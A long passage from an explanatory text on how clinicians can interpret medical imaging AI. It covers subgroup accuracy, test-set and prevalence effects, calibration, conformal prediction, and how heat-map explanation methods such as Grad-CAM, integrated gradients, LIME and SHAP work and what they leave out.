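| Standing | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| Lying down | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The 90% is correct overall, but it isn't the rate for either group. So few of the patients were lying down that the model could have missed all 20 of them and still reached 90% by catching everyone else.

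Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for this worst case:

lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of the patients

Walston and colleagues applied the formula to Lunit INSIGHT CXR, whose sensitivity averaged 84% across the published results they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66% without changing the overall figure. This is the lowest value the arithmetic allows, not evidence that the product works badly for women. For a subgroup that makes up 14% of patients, the lowest possible value is zero. Strictly, the calculation should use the subgroup's share of patients with the disease, because sensitivity is measured only in those patients.

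Gaps of this size occur. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a research model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 87% overall but ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, sex and race.

An algorithm then sorted the X-rays into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and image features from a second, non-medical AI model. Accuracy now ranged from 61% to 92%, and sensitivity from 10% to 98%. The group with 10% sensitivity had unusually many men with a high body mass index. Its accuracy was 89%, slightly above average, because most of its patients had normal hearts and the model usually did not flag them.

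The method probably exaggerates some of the gaps, because the algorithm used the model's scores to form the groups, and a group of X-rays with high scores is bound to have few misses and many false alarms. But the scores are unlikely to explain the gaps entirely. Two groups both stood out for tubes and other support devices, yet sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, and the recorded characteristics did not explain the difference. Without a description that separates such groups, a clinician can't tell which group's error rate applies to a patient.

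### How a test can mislead

A developer can also get a misleading figure by testing on too many obvious cases. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, evaluated Aidoc's software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on 30,678 CT scans. The software detected 99.3% of saddle emboli, which are large clots that straddle the point where the main artery divides. It detected 91.2% of clots in the main and lobar arteries, 82.3% of those in the next branches down, and 72.9% of those confined to the smallest branches assessed.

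With those figures, a test set split evenly between the two easiest kinds would give a sensitivity of about 95%, and one split evenly between the two hardest would give about 78%. Mansuri and colleagues measured an overall sensitivity of 86.8%, compared with 94.9% in the FDA summary. They caution that the software version may have differed as well as the patients. The summary doesn't include the clots' locations, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from easier cases. The 86.8% may also be too high, because Mansuri and colleagues left out almost a quarter of the original scans, those with unclear reports or poor image quality.

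Another problem is that the diagnoses used to test a model can be wrong. Mansuri and colleagues used a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, and it agreed with experts 97% of the time, which shows only that it read the reports correctly. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax and radiologists report 80 of them. A model flags 76 of those 80, plus 5 of the 20 the radiologists missed. Its true sensitivity is 81%, but a test against the reports would give 95% and count the five extra cases as false alarms.

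Careful testers can define the same disease differently. Basar and colleagues confirmed each pneumothorax with CT but counted it only if radiologists could also see it on the X-ray, while Nakamura and colleagues counted every pneumothorax on CT. This is probably one reason sensitivity was 90% in the first study and 61% in the second, though the products and patients also differed. A doctor who wants to know whether a breathless patient can safely go home needs the sensitivity for every pneumothorax on CT, because air that doesn't show on the X-ray may still matter.

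Developers also tend to include far more sick patients in their tests than a clinic would see. *Comp2Comp* (2026) describes a test of an open-source CT tool in which 36% of patients had an abdominal aortic aneurysm. This is reasonable, since a random sample might contain too few cases to measure sensitivity well. But the test's positive predictive value then doesn't apply where the disease is rarer. In the CXRDetectAI test, 23% of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax and 90% of the flags were right. If 2% had shown one, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only 38% of the flags would have been right.

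A probability that a model displays has the same weakness, because it reflects how common the disease was in the model's training population. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give an invented example from breast imaging. A model is trained in a population where 10% of lesions belong in the more suspicious of two categories, and it reports a 30% chance that a new lesion belongs there. In a clinic where 40% of lesions do, the same image should get 72%. The correction uses the same odds calculation as before. The prior odds rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so the reported odds of 3:7 become 18:7.

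Finally, a threshold chosen at one hospital may not work at another. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports that one model's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at a new hospital, although its AUROC stayed above 0.82. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model tested on two groups of men who had come for screening. At a threshold chosen for high specificity, the model more than doubled unnecessary biopsies in one group, compared with radiologists' readings, while finding about 26% more high-grade cancers. In the other group, it cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%. The AUROC was higher in the group with the extra biopsies, 0.89 against 0.84.

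### What the public record contains

A clinician checking for these problems would naturally start with the regulator's public summary, but it often lacks even the basic figures. Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's online records for 903 AI devices and found that only 505 reported a clinical performance study. Of those 505, 36.2% gave a sensitivity and 34.9% a specificity, so at most one in five of the 903 devices had both of the accuracy figures that Bayes' rule needs. Information on sex subgroups was available for 28.7% of the 505, and on age subgroups for 23.2%.

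In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and set aside 586 that had no relevant evidence. Among the remaining 519 summaries, 33.5% described testing across several sites, devices or outside datasets (about 16% of all 1,105), and 25.0% gave evidence about subgroups or fairness (about 12% of all 1,105). The share of analysed summaries with subgroup or fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

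It is also often unclear who took part in the tests. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found no demographic information for 95.5% of 691 devices. Reviewers count different things as disclosure, which may be why these percentages vary so much.

Similar gaps exist outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any authorised product in its Japanese sample. Three products, 15% of the sample, had results compared by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on one make of scanner and 69% on another.

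A manufacturer may have run tests that the public summary leaves out. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics sometimes mistake limited disclosure for weak validation. A hospital can therefore ask the manufacturer for more evidence. For the four American product classes described earlier, the labelling must include detailed test results, so the user manual may contain a breakdown that the public summary lacks.

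Journal articles supply only some of the missing information. Of the 545 studies Walston and colleagues found that tested commercial radiology AI, only 77 gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the product's results for it. More than half of the 252 products had only one study. Evidence that patients do better with AI is even rarer. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), only 3 of 1,059 FDA-cleared radiology devices had a registered prospective trial.

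### Running a local audit

A hospital can audit the model's accuracy on its own patients. The auditors should take consecutive patients, because hand-picking cases would again favour obvious ones. Someone who can't see the model's output then decides who had the disease, using CT or follow-up where possible. Including only patients who had a CT scan would skew the audit towards more complicated cases, so the auditors also need a way to settle the diagnosis in everyone else. They count the flagged and unflagged patients among both the sick and the healthy, and record the threshold and software version.

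Suppose the audit includes 30 patients with a pneumothorax and the model flagged 27 of them. That is 90%, the same as on the accuracy sheet. But another 30 patients might give a different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Walston and colleagues also use:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, 0.9, *n* is the number of patients, 30, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 74% to 97%, so the audit is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about one pneumothorax in four to one in thirty.

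Collecting those 30 cases would take about 1,500 consecutive X-rays at a prevalence of 2%. Smaller audits can reveal almost nothing about sensitivity. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) used a radiologist's reading of 200 randomly chosen outpatient X-rays to estimate pneumothorax sensitivity at 80%, with an interval from 45% to 100%. Detecting four of five cases would produce that interval.

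Measuring sensitivity separately for each subgroup requires more patients. Walston and colleagues estimate that a tuberculosis study needs 139 male and 139 female patients with the disease to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points for each sex. If 10% of patients have the disease, the study needs about 2,800 patients in total.

Even a modest audit can give the hospital a fairly good idea of what a flag means for the injured patient, but not of whether the absence of one is reassuring. The same 1,500 X-rays include 1,470 without a pneumothorax. If the model leaves 90% of those unflagged, the interval for specificity is only about 88% to 91%. With a 30% prior and 90% specificity, a sensitivity anywhere between 74% and 97% puts the patient's chance of pneumothorax between 76% and 81% after a flag, and between 1.4% and 11% without one.

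If the hospital only needs to know how often a flag is correct, it can review just the flagged X-rays and count how many are right. This measures the positive predictive value for its own patients without estimating a prior, but it does not find the cases the software missed. The hospital should repeat either kind of audit when the software, the scanners or the mix of patients changes.

With enough cases from the right group, accuracy figures can justify a specific degree of belief that this patient has a pneumothorax. A reliabilist may hold that the belief needs no other justification. But a clinician can't tell from the figures what in the X-ray produced the flag. The audit would produce the same counts whether all the model's correct flags came from the edge of the lung or half of them came from chest drains. A clinician using these figures would give two injured patients the same 79.4%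 chance of pneumothorax, even if the model flagged one because of a drain and the other because of a collapsed lung.

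## Using the model's confidence in the case at hand

Based on the flag alone, the injured patient's chance of pneumothorax is 79.4%. The doctor can make a better estimate by also using this patient's score, 0.83, which is shown on the screen. Reading that score as an 83% chance of pneumothorax would happen to be about right for this patient, but almost five times too high for an average emergency patient with the same score.

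### Why 0.83 doesn't mean 83%

Training tends to pull a network's scores towards real frequencies, but developers often skew the training on purpose. Pneumothorax is rare, so a network could get most labels right by always scoring it near zero. To counter this, Chapagai and colleagues gave each training X-ray with a pneumothorax eight times the weight of one without. A network that learned perfectly with this weighting would give odds eight times too high. Its score of 0.83 would correspond to odds of about 4.9 to 1, which divided by eight is 0.61 to 1, or a 38% chance of pneumothorax.

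A number labelled "confidence" may not be meant as a probability. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a screen that showed readers the AI's diagnosis of a joint X-ray beside a confidence score, and states that the score is not the probability that the diagnosis is correct.

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 83% of patients who score around 0.83 have the disease. To check this, testers group patients by score and compare each group's average score with the share who have the disease. A calibration plot graphs one against the other.

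*Explainable diffusion–perfusion radiomics using apparent diffusion coefficient and arterial spin labeling* compares scores with outcomes for a model that predicts from MRI whether a brain tumour has a molecular change called ATRX loss. Among the 88 patients with low scores, the average score was 0.06, and 12.5% had the change. Among the 11 with middle scores, the average was 0.46, and 55% had it. Among the seven with high scores, the average was 0.80, but only two had it. Although this last group is small, the Wilson interval for two in seven is 8% to 64%, which excludes the 80% that the average score implies.

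Researchers often condense the plot into one number, the *expected calibration error*:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of patients) × |average score − share with the disease|

For the brain tumour model, this comes to about ten percentage points, but in the high-scoring group, where a doctor would be most likely to act, the scores were 52 points too high. The result also depends on how the testers divide the scores into groups. The *Brier score* needs no groups, because it averages the squared gap between each patient's score and the outcome, counted as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. For a score of 0.83, the squared gap is 0.03 if the patient has the disease and 0.69 if not.

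The reporting guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* warns that a high AUROC is no substitute for these checks. Halving every score would keep their order, and therefore the AUROC, the same, but it would make the probabilities badly wrong.

### Likelihood ratios by score band

The doctor can use an uncalibrated score if someone has counted how often sick and healthy patients receive similar scores. Suppose the hospital has tested the invented model on 100 patients with a pneumothorax and 900 without.

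| Score | With pneumothorax | Without | Likelihood ratio | Chance, prior 2% | Chance, prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50 | 51% | 96% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 10 | 17% | 81% |
| Threshold to 0.8 | 10 | 54 | 1.67 | 3% | 42% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 0.11 | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The three flagged bands together contain 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The band from 0.8 to 0.9 contains 30% of the sick patients and 3% of the healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the prior odds by 10 gives a probability of disease of 17% for an average emergency patient and 81% for the injured one.

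So the same flag can mean a 51%, 17% or 3% chance of pneumothorax in an average emergency patient. *An objective structural and functional reference standard in glaucoma* applies the same method, there called interval likelihood ratios, to a deep-learning model for eye disease.

Splitting the patients into bands leaves fewer in each, so each likelihood ratio is less certain. The standard 95% interval for the top band's likelihood ratio runs from about 25 to 99, which at a 2% prior means a chance of pneumothorax between 34% and 67%. For the lowest flagged band, the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.2, which includes 1, so a flag there may be no evidence of pneumothorax. A sheet that gives only sensitivity and specificity doesn't contain the counts for each band, so the hospital has to get them from the manufacturer or from its own audit.

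### How calibration fails at a new hospital

If the disease becomes more or less common, the model's scores will be miscalibrated, but likelihood ratios can stay accurate because the doctor supplies the prior separately. Likelihood ratios become inaccurate when something changes the scores themselves. For example, if a new scanner produces harsher contrast and healthy lungs start to score 0.85, more healthy patients fall in the band from 0.8 to 0.9, and its likelihood ratio drops.

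Engineers can correct calibration without retraining the network. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, divides *z*, the network's last number before the score, by a constant *T*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A *T* above 1 pulls all the scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1, but their order stays the same. Engineers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled patients, normally from the hospital where they developed the model.

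Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether the correction travels. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from Stanford, fitted *T* there, and ran the networks on X-rays from another American hospital. Both had been slightly too cautious at Stanford, so *T* came out at about 0.8 for pneumothorax, which would turn a score of 0.83 into roughly 0.87. At the new hospital, the correction barely changed the calibration error. But the networks' average confidence in their wrong pneumothorax results rose from 83% to 86% in one network and from 79% to 82% in the other. (Confidence here refers to whichever answer the network gave, so a score of 0.1 is 90% confidence that there is no pneumothorax.)

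The rise is unsurprising, since any *T* below 1 makes every answer more confident, right or wrong, but the lack of any clear gain in return counts against the correction. Zhang and colleagues fitted it on only 202 X-rays, so a larger set might have done better. Before correction, one network had a calibration error of 2 percentage points for pneumothorax but 18 points for fluid around the lungs, on X-rays from the same hospital, so a hospital has to check calibration separately for each finding.

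It is hard to choose a better correction in advance. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compares seven calibration methods on models that take both images and text, and finds that their ranking in the original setting only weakly predicts their ranking in a new one. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, four of them medical. Averaging several models improved calibration in both the original setting and the new one, but methods that helped in the new setting often worsened calibration in the original. The hospital still has to compare the model's scores with outcomes in its own patients.

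### Signals from a single X-ray

The simplest sign of doubt that doesn't require a probability is a score close to the threshold. A small change in the image or the model can push such a score across it. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that when models were repeatedly retrained, on clinical data rather than images, the decisions that flipped were mostly those near the threshold.

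A score close to the threshold is a weak sign that a flag is a false alarm. Chapagai and colleagues measured how well distance from the threshold separated correct flags from false alarms at three sites. The AUROC was mostly between 0.61 and 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In one network's results from Vietnam, 57% of all flags were false alarms, compared with 42% of the half furthest above the threshold.

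Software can also score slightly altered copies of the X-ray, such as the mirror image Chapagai and colleagues used. If the original scores 0.83, a mirror-image score of 0.81 means the result is stable, while 0.46 means the flag depends on something that has little to do with whether the lung has collapsed. This check was usually no better than distance from the threshold, though it did about as well for one network at Stanford. A chest drain or a fold of skin also appears in the mirror image, so similar scores can't rule out either as the cause of the flag.

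A third possibility is to train several models and compare their scores. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* measures how far the average score is from 0.5 and how spread out the scores are. The average can be far from 0.5 even when the scores are widely spread. Five models that score an X-ray 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.85 have the same average as five that score it 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.26, but in the second group one score is well below 0.5.

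Such measures can identify cases in which a model does only slightly better than chance. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* describes a set of 20 models that assessed 883 lung nodules on CT. The AUROC was 0.93 for the 90% of nodules with the lowest uncertainty and 0.62 for the rest. Part of that drop is expected, because the uncertain nodules tend to have similar, middling scores and are harder to rank. A doctor would still want to know if a patient's nodule is in the uncertain group.

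These signals overlap, so the doctor shouldn't multiply the odds by 10 for the score and then again for agreement with the mirror image. To combine them, the hospital would have to count how often sick patients and healthy patients show both.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Developers usually train many versions of a network and sell one. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) examined how that choice affects individual patients. They trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50. The models in each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Within almost every group, the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

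Even so, their results differed on individual images. At least one of the 50 models gave a different answer from the others on 1.2% of images in the most stable batch, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, which assessed breast ultrasound scans. Some of those patients would have received a different result if the developer had started training from a different random number.

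The models may differ more than they appear to. The ultrasound test had only 156 images, so accuracies could differ by many percentage points without the test detecting it. A stricter, image-by-image comparison found more differences. On abdominal CT, only about one in eight models of one design was indistinguishable from the best of its batch. But a developer with a small test set can't tell which version is best either.

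This complicates the reliabilist's case for trusting a proven model. Suppose ten versions of a model have the same record, and six flag the patient while four don't. The record supports the six and the four equally well. A reliabilist can reply that the versions have a worse record on patients they disagree about, and that this patient is one of them. That is a good reply, but only someone with access to several versions can tell which patients those are. A hospital that has bought one version has to rely on the maker to run the others.

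Lockfisch and colleagues also tried letting groups of two, five or ten models answer only when they all agreed. The answers became more accurate, but some patients got none. On chest X-rays, however, all the models got some images wrong. They had learned from the same X-rays and labels, and had probably learned the same mistakes.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a score into a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true diagnosis at a rate the hospital chooses, say 90%. The method requires labelled cases from the hospital, but the scores do not have to be calibrated.

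For each of 99 such patients, the software calculates the model's error as 1 minus the score the model gave the correct answer. If the model gives pneumothorax a score of 0.70 in a patient who has one, the error is 0.30. If it gives pneumothorax 0.20 in a healthy patient, the correct answer scored 0.80, so the error is 0.20. The software sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that error is 0.75, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis whose error would be 0.75 or less if it were correct.

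For the injured patient, the software includes "pneumothorax", which has a value of 0.17, and excludes "no pneumothorax", which has a value of 0.83. For a patient who scores 0.60, it includes both diagnoses, which amounts to giving no answer.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the value for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This reasoning no longer holds with a new scanner or patients from a different population.

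Even when the rate holds, it is an average over patients. Software that gave every emergency patient the set "no pneumothorax" would be right for 98% of them and meet a 90% target, but it would miss every pneumothorax. The hospital can prevent this by lining up sick and healthy patients separately, which secures the rate within each group. It could do the same for patients with chest drains if it had enough of them. It can't secure a rate for a single patient, because that patient's set either contains the right diagnosis or doesn't.

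Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues adapt the idea to urgent head CT scans in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*. Their software sorts patients into high risk, low risk and undecided, and uses local scans to guarantee a chosen positive predictive value in the high-risk group. A doctor may find that figure easier to use than a set of diagnoses, but it is also an average, so a patient with a severe head injury and one with a mild headache can both be in the high-risk group with quite different chances of a bleed.

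### Showing the uncertainty to readers

A model's confidence helps doctors only if seeing it makes them read images better. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports promising results for mammography. The results come from a talk, "Uncertainty-aware AI guidance improves mammography screening interpretation", that Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do gave at the Radiological Society of North America meeting that ended on December 3. Their software puts each mammogram in one of three zones: one where readers can rely on the AI's positive result, one where they can rely on its negative result, and one where the guidance is to rely on their own judgement.

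Sensitivity averaged 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. The negative predictive value, the share of women with a negative reading who had no cancer, was 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4% respectively.

Those last figures must come from a test in which cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. A third of the women cleared without AI had cancer. At an ordinary screening visit, fewer than one woman in a hundred has breast cancer, so even if a reader cleared everybody, fewer than 1% of the cleared women would have it. At any plausible specificity, roughly half the cases in the test must have been cancers, and readers may behave differently when cancer is that common.

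The study found no statistically significant difference in specificity or AUROC, but a small study can easily miss such a difference, so the extra cancers detected may have come with extra false alarms. Hall doesn't say how many readers or cases the study included, and Bahl herself called for larger studies.

Results were less encouraging in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), where clinicians judged breast cancer cases with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI displayed low confidence, clinicians agreed with it less and took longer, but their accuracy did not change significantly. When it displayed high confidence, their accuracy fell slightly, possibly because they relied on the AI too much.

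*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a test in which five experts saw an uncertainty score beside each AI classification of a blood cell. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had deliberately included wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores, which would encourage experts to accept them. Thirty responses are too few to establish whether the scores helped in other cases.

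### Confident errors

The score can add a good deal to the doctor's justification. Here it raises the probability that the injured patient has the condition from 79% to 81%, which changes nothing, but a score in another band would have put it at 96% or 42%. At 42%, a doctor who might otherwise have inserted a chest drain has a strong reason to get an ultrasound or CT scan first.

High confidence is less reliable than it looks. At the new hospital, one of Zhang and colleagues' networks gave 26 X-rays a score of 0.9 or more for pneumothorax. According to labels that software had extracted from the radiology reports, 18 of them showed the condition and 8 did not. Some of those 8 labels may be wrong, but a doctor who accepted all 26 diagnoses would probably have been wrong several times.

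Such errors matter most when no radiologist checks the AI's decision. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch simulation on more than 40,000 screening examinations, in which AI decided alone when its prediction counted as certain and radiologists read the rest. Radiologists' workload fell by 38%, with no change in the rates of recall or cancer detection. But AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* shows the mammogram of a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI would not have recalled her, and its prediction counted as certain, although one of the two radiologists in the real screening programme had found her mammogram suspicious.

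Nor does the score explain anything about the image, since a visible lung edge and a chest drain can both lead to 0.83.

In the earlier example, the patient's lung has expanded after treatment but the drain is still in place. A model that has learned to associate drains with pneumothorax might score the new X-ray 0.97 and its mirror image 0.96. Other models trained on the same archive would probably agree, and the conformal set would contain only "pneumothorax". A doctor who relied on any of these signals would trust a false result. To discover the mistake by examining the model, somebody would have to find out which part of the X-ray had raised the score.

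## Reading a heat map: how it is made and what it leaves out

Heat maps are the usual tool for finding which part of an X-ray raised the score. Suppose the map shows a red patch over the top of the injured patient's left lung. The patch's exact meaning depends on how the software made the map, but it is narrower than "the model detected a pneumothorax here," which is how the doctor may read it.

### Adding up the feature maps

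The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of small grids called *feature maps*. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained on chest X-rays produces 1,024 feature maps, each ten cells by ten. Many networks then average each feature map, multiply the average by a weight and add up the results. The total is *z*, the number that the network converts into a score between 0 and 1.

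Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the same weights to make a picture. They multiplied each feature map by its weight and added the maps together cell by cell, without averaging them first. The result is a *class activation map*, or CAM:

CAM(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here *f₁(x, y)* is the value of the first feature map at one cell, and *w₁* is that map's weight for the diagnosis. A CAM shows where the patterns that raised or lowered *z* were.

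A hypothetical network with two feature maps of four cells each shows the arithmetic. Map A responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and has a weight of 2. Map B responds to normal lung markings, which are evidence against a pneumothorax, and has a weight of −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
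| CAM (2 × A − 1 × B) | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

The CAM's average, 1, is also *z*, which researchers call the class score. It gives a final score of 0.73.

Some networks do more complicated arithmetic after the last feature maps, so they have no single weight for each map. For these, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight with a *gradient*, which measures how fast *z* changes when a number inside the network rises slightly:

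α₁ = average over all cells of the gradient of *z* with respect to f₁(x, y)

Grad-CAM(x, y) = α₁f₁(x, y) + α₂f₂(x, y) + …, with negative totals set to 0

In the example, adding 1 to any cell of map A raises the map's average by 0.25 and *z* by 0.5, so α is 0.5 for map A. For map B it is −0.25. The totals are 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which are the CAM values divided by four. Grad-CAM then sets the negative totals to zero, so only the top left cell is highlighted.

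Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the areas that count against "cat" probably belong to the dog. In a chest X-ray, areas that count against a diagnosis may be important evidence. The normal lung markings in the example lowered *z* from 2 to 1, but the heat map doesn't show them. A patient without those markings would score 0.88 and one with markings three times as strong would score 0.27, yet both would have the same Grad-CAM map as the patient in the example.

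The evidence against a diagnosis is easy to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues also reverse the sign of the gradients to show which areas lower the score. In the example, this would highlight the two bottom cells. A radiologist who saw both maps would know that some areas counted for the diagnosis and others against it.

### The map as a rearrangement of the score

In any network that averages its feature maps and then applies one set of weights, the cells of the CAM average to *z*, apart from a constant. Chapagai and colleagues therefore describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence already in the score. The map shows how much each cell contributed to the score, but it gives no additional reason to believe that the score is right.

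In the earlier example, a score between 0.8 and 0.9 multiplied the odds of a pneumothorax by 10. A doctor who then raised the odds again because the heat map was bright would be counting the same evidence twice.

The location is still new information, because the same *z* could have come from any cell. Only testing can show whether the location helps separate correct flags from false alarms.

The exact link between map and score also depends on the network's design. A vision transformer may have no averaging step. Engineers can still apply Grad-CAM to one, but Chapagai and colleagues found that the resulting maps were much less specific about location.

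### Gradients for each pixel

A gradient map works on the image's pixels instead of the feature maps. The method goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For each pixel, the software calculates how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map therefore shows which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly, but these may not be the pixels that produced the score.

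*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a simple function to show that the gradient can be zero for a sign that produced the entire score. Suppose the score rises in step with the strength of the sign until both reach 1, then stays flat. If a patient's sign has a strength of 2, making it slightly stronger or weaker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero.

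Their solution, *integrated gradients*, compares the patient's image with a *baseline*, often a completely black image. The software moves from the baseline to the patient's image in small steps, usually between 20 and 300, and averages the gradient along the way:

credit for a pixel = (its value in the image − its value in the baseline) × its average gradient

In the example, the sign's strength goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5, and the sign gets a credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The credits for all the pixels add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's score, so integrated gradients shows how much of that difference each pixel accounts for.

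The baseline matters especially for a pneumothorax because air looks black on an X-ray. If a pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, the first part of the formula is zero, so the pixel gets no credit however much the model relied on its darkness. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* reports that integrated gradients with a black baseline underestimates the importance of darker pixels. With a white baseline, the brightest pixels, such as those of metal, get no credit.

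Engineers can average the results from a black and a white baseline, but neither looks like a patient without a pneumothorax. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that every baseline assumes something about what it means for a feature to be missing. For one of their methods, Chapagai and colleagues used 50 other patients' X-rays as the comparison. This is closer to asking why this patient scored higher than others, as a doctor would.

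### Hiding parts of the image

Another approach is to change the image and run the model again. In *occlusion*, the software covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to test whether a network was recognising objects or relying on their surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball.

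*LIME* hides many patches at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels and make many copies with different random patches greyed out. They run the model on every copy and look for a simple sum, with one weight per patch, that predicts the model's scores. The software chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

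sum over all copies of: closeness to the original × (model's score − predicted score)²

LIME finds the simple weighted sum that best imitates the model on images like this one. The map shows the patches with the largest weights.

*SHAP*, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also splits the score into a starting value and a contribution from each patch. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) explains that LIME finds its weights by regression, while SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. In principle, the software starts with every patch hidden, reveals them one by one and records how much each adds to the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each patch's contribution. An image has too many orders to try them all, so the software estimates the average.

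These methods can give very different results for the same model and X-ray. Suppose an X-ray shows the edge of a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and the model gives it a score of 0.83. Hiding either feature alone lowers the score to 0.80, and hiding both lowers it to 0.03.

| Method | Credit for the lung's edge | Credit for the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.03 to 0.40 | 0.03 to 0.40 |
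| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Occlusion gives almost no credit to either feature, because when it is hidden the other one keeps the score high. A feature adds 0.77 if the software reveals it first and 0.03 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.40. LIME's result depends on how much more weight it gives to copies close to the original. These results are all correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor who saw only the occlusion map might conclude that the drain hardly mattered.

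Methods can also disagree when a model's output depends on two signs together. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the numbers are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

The colour used to cover a patch also affects the heat map. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes two options, the patch's own average colour or a fixed colour, with grey as the default. Filling a patch of black air with its average colour barely changes it, so the air would seem unimportant. Filling it with grey removes the darkness but creates a block that no real X-ray contains. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may then fall only because the network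 was not trained on such images.

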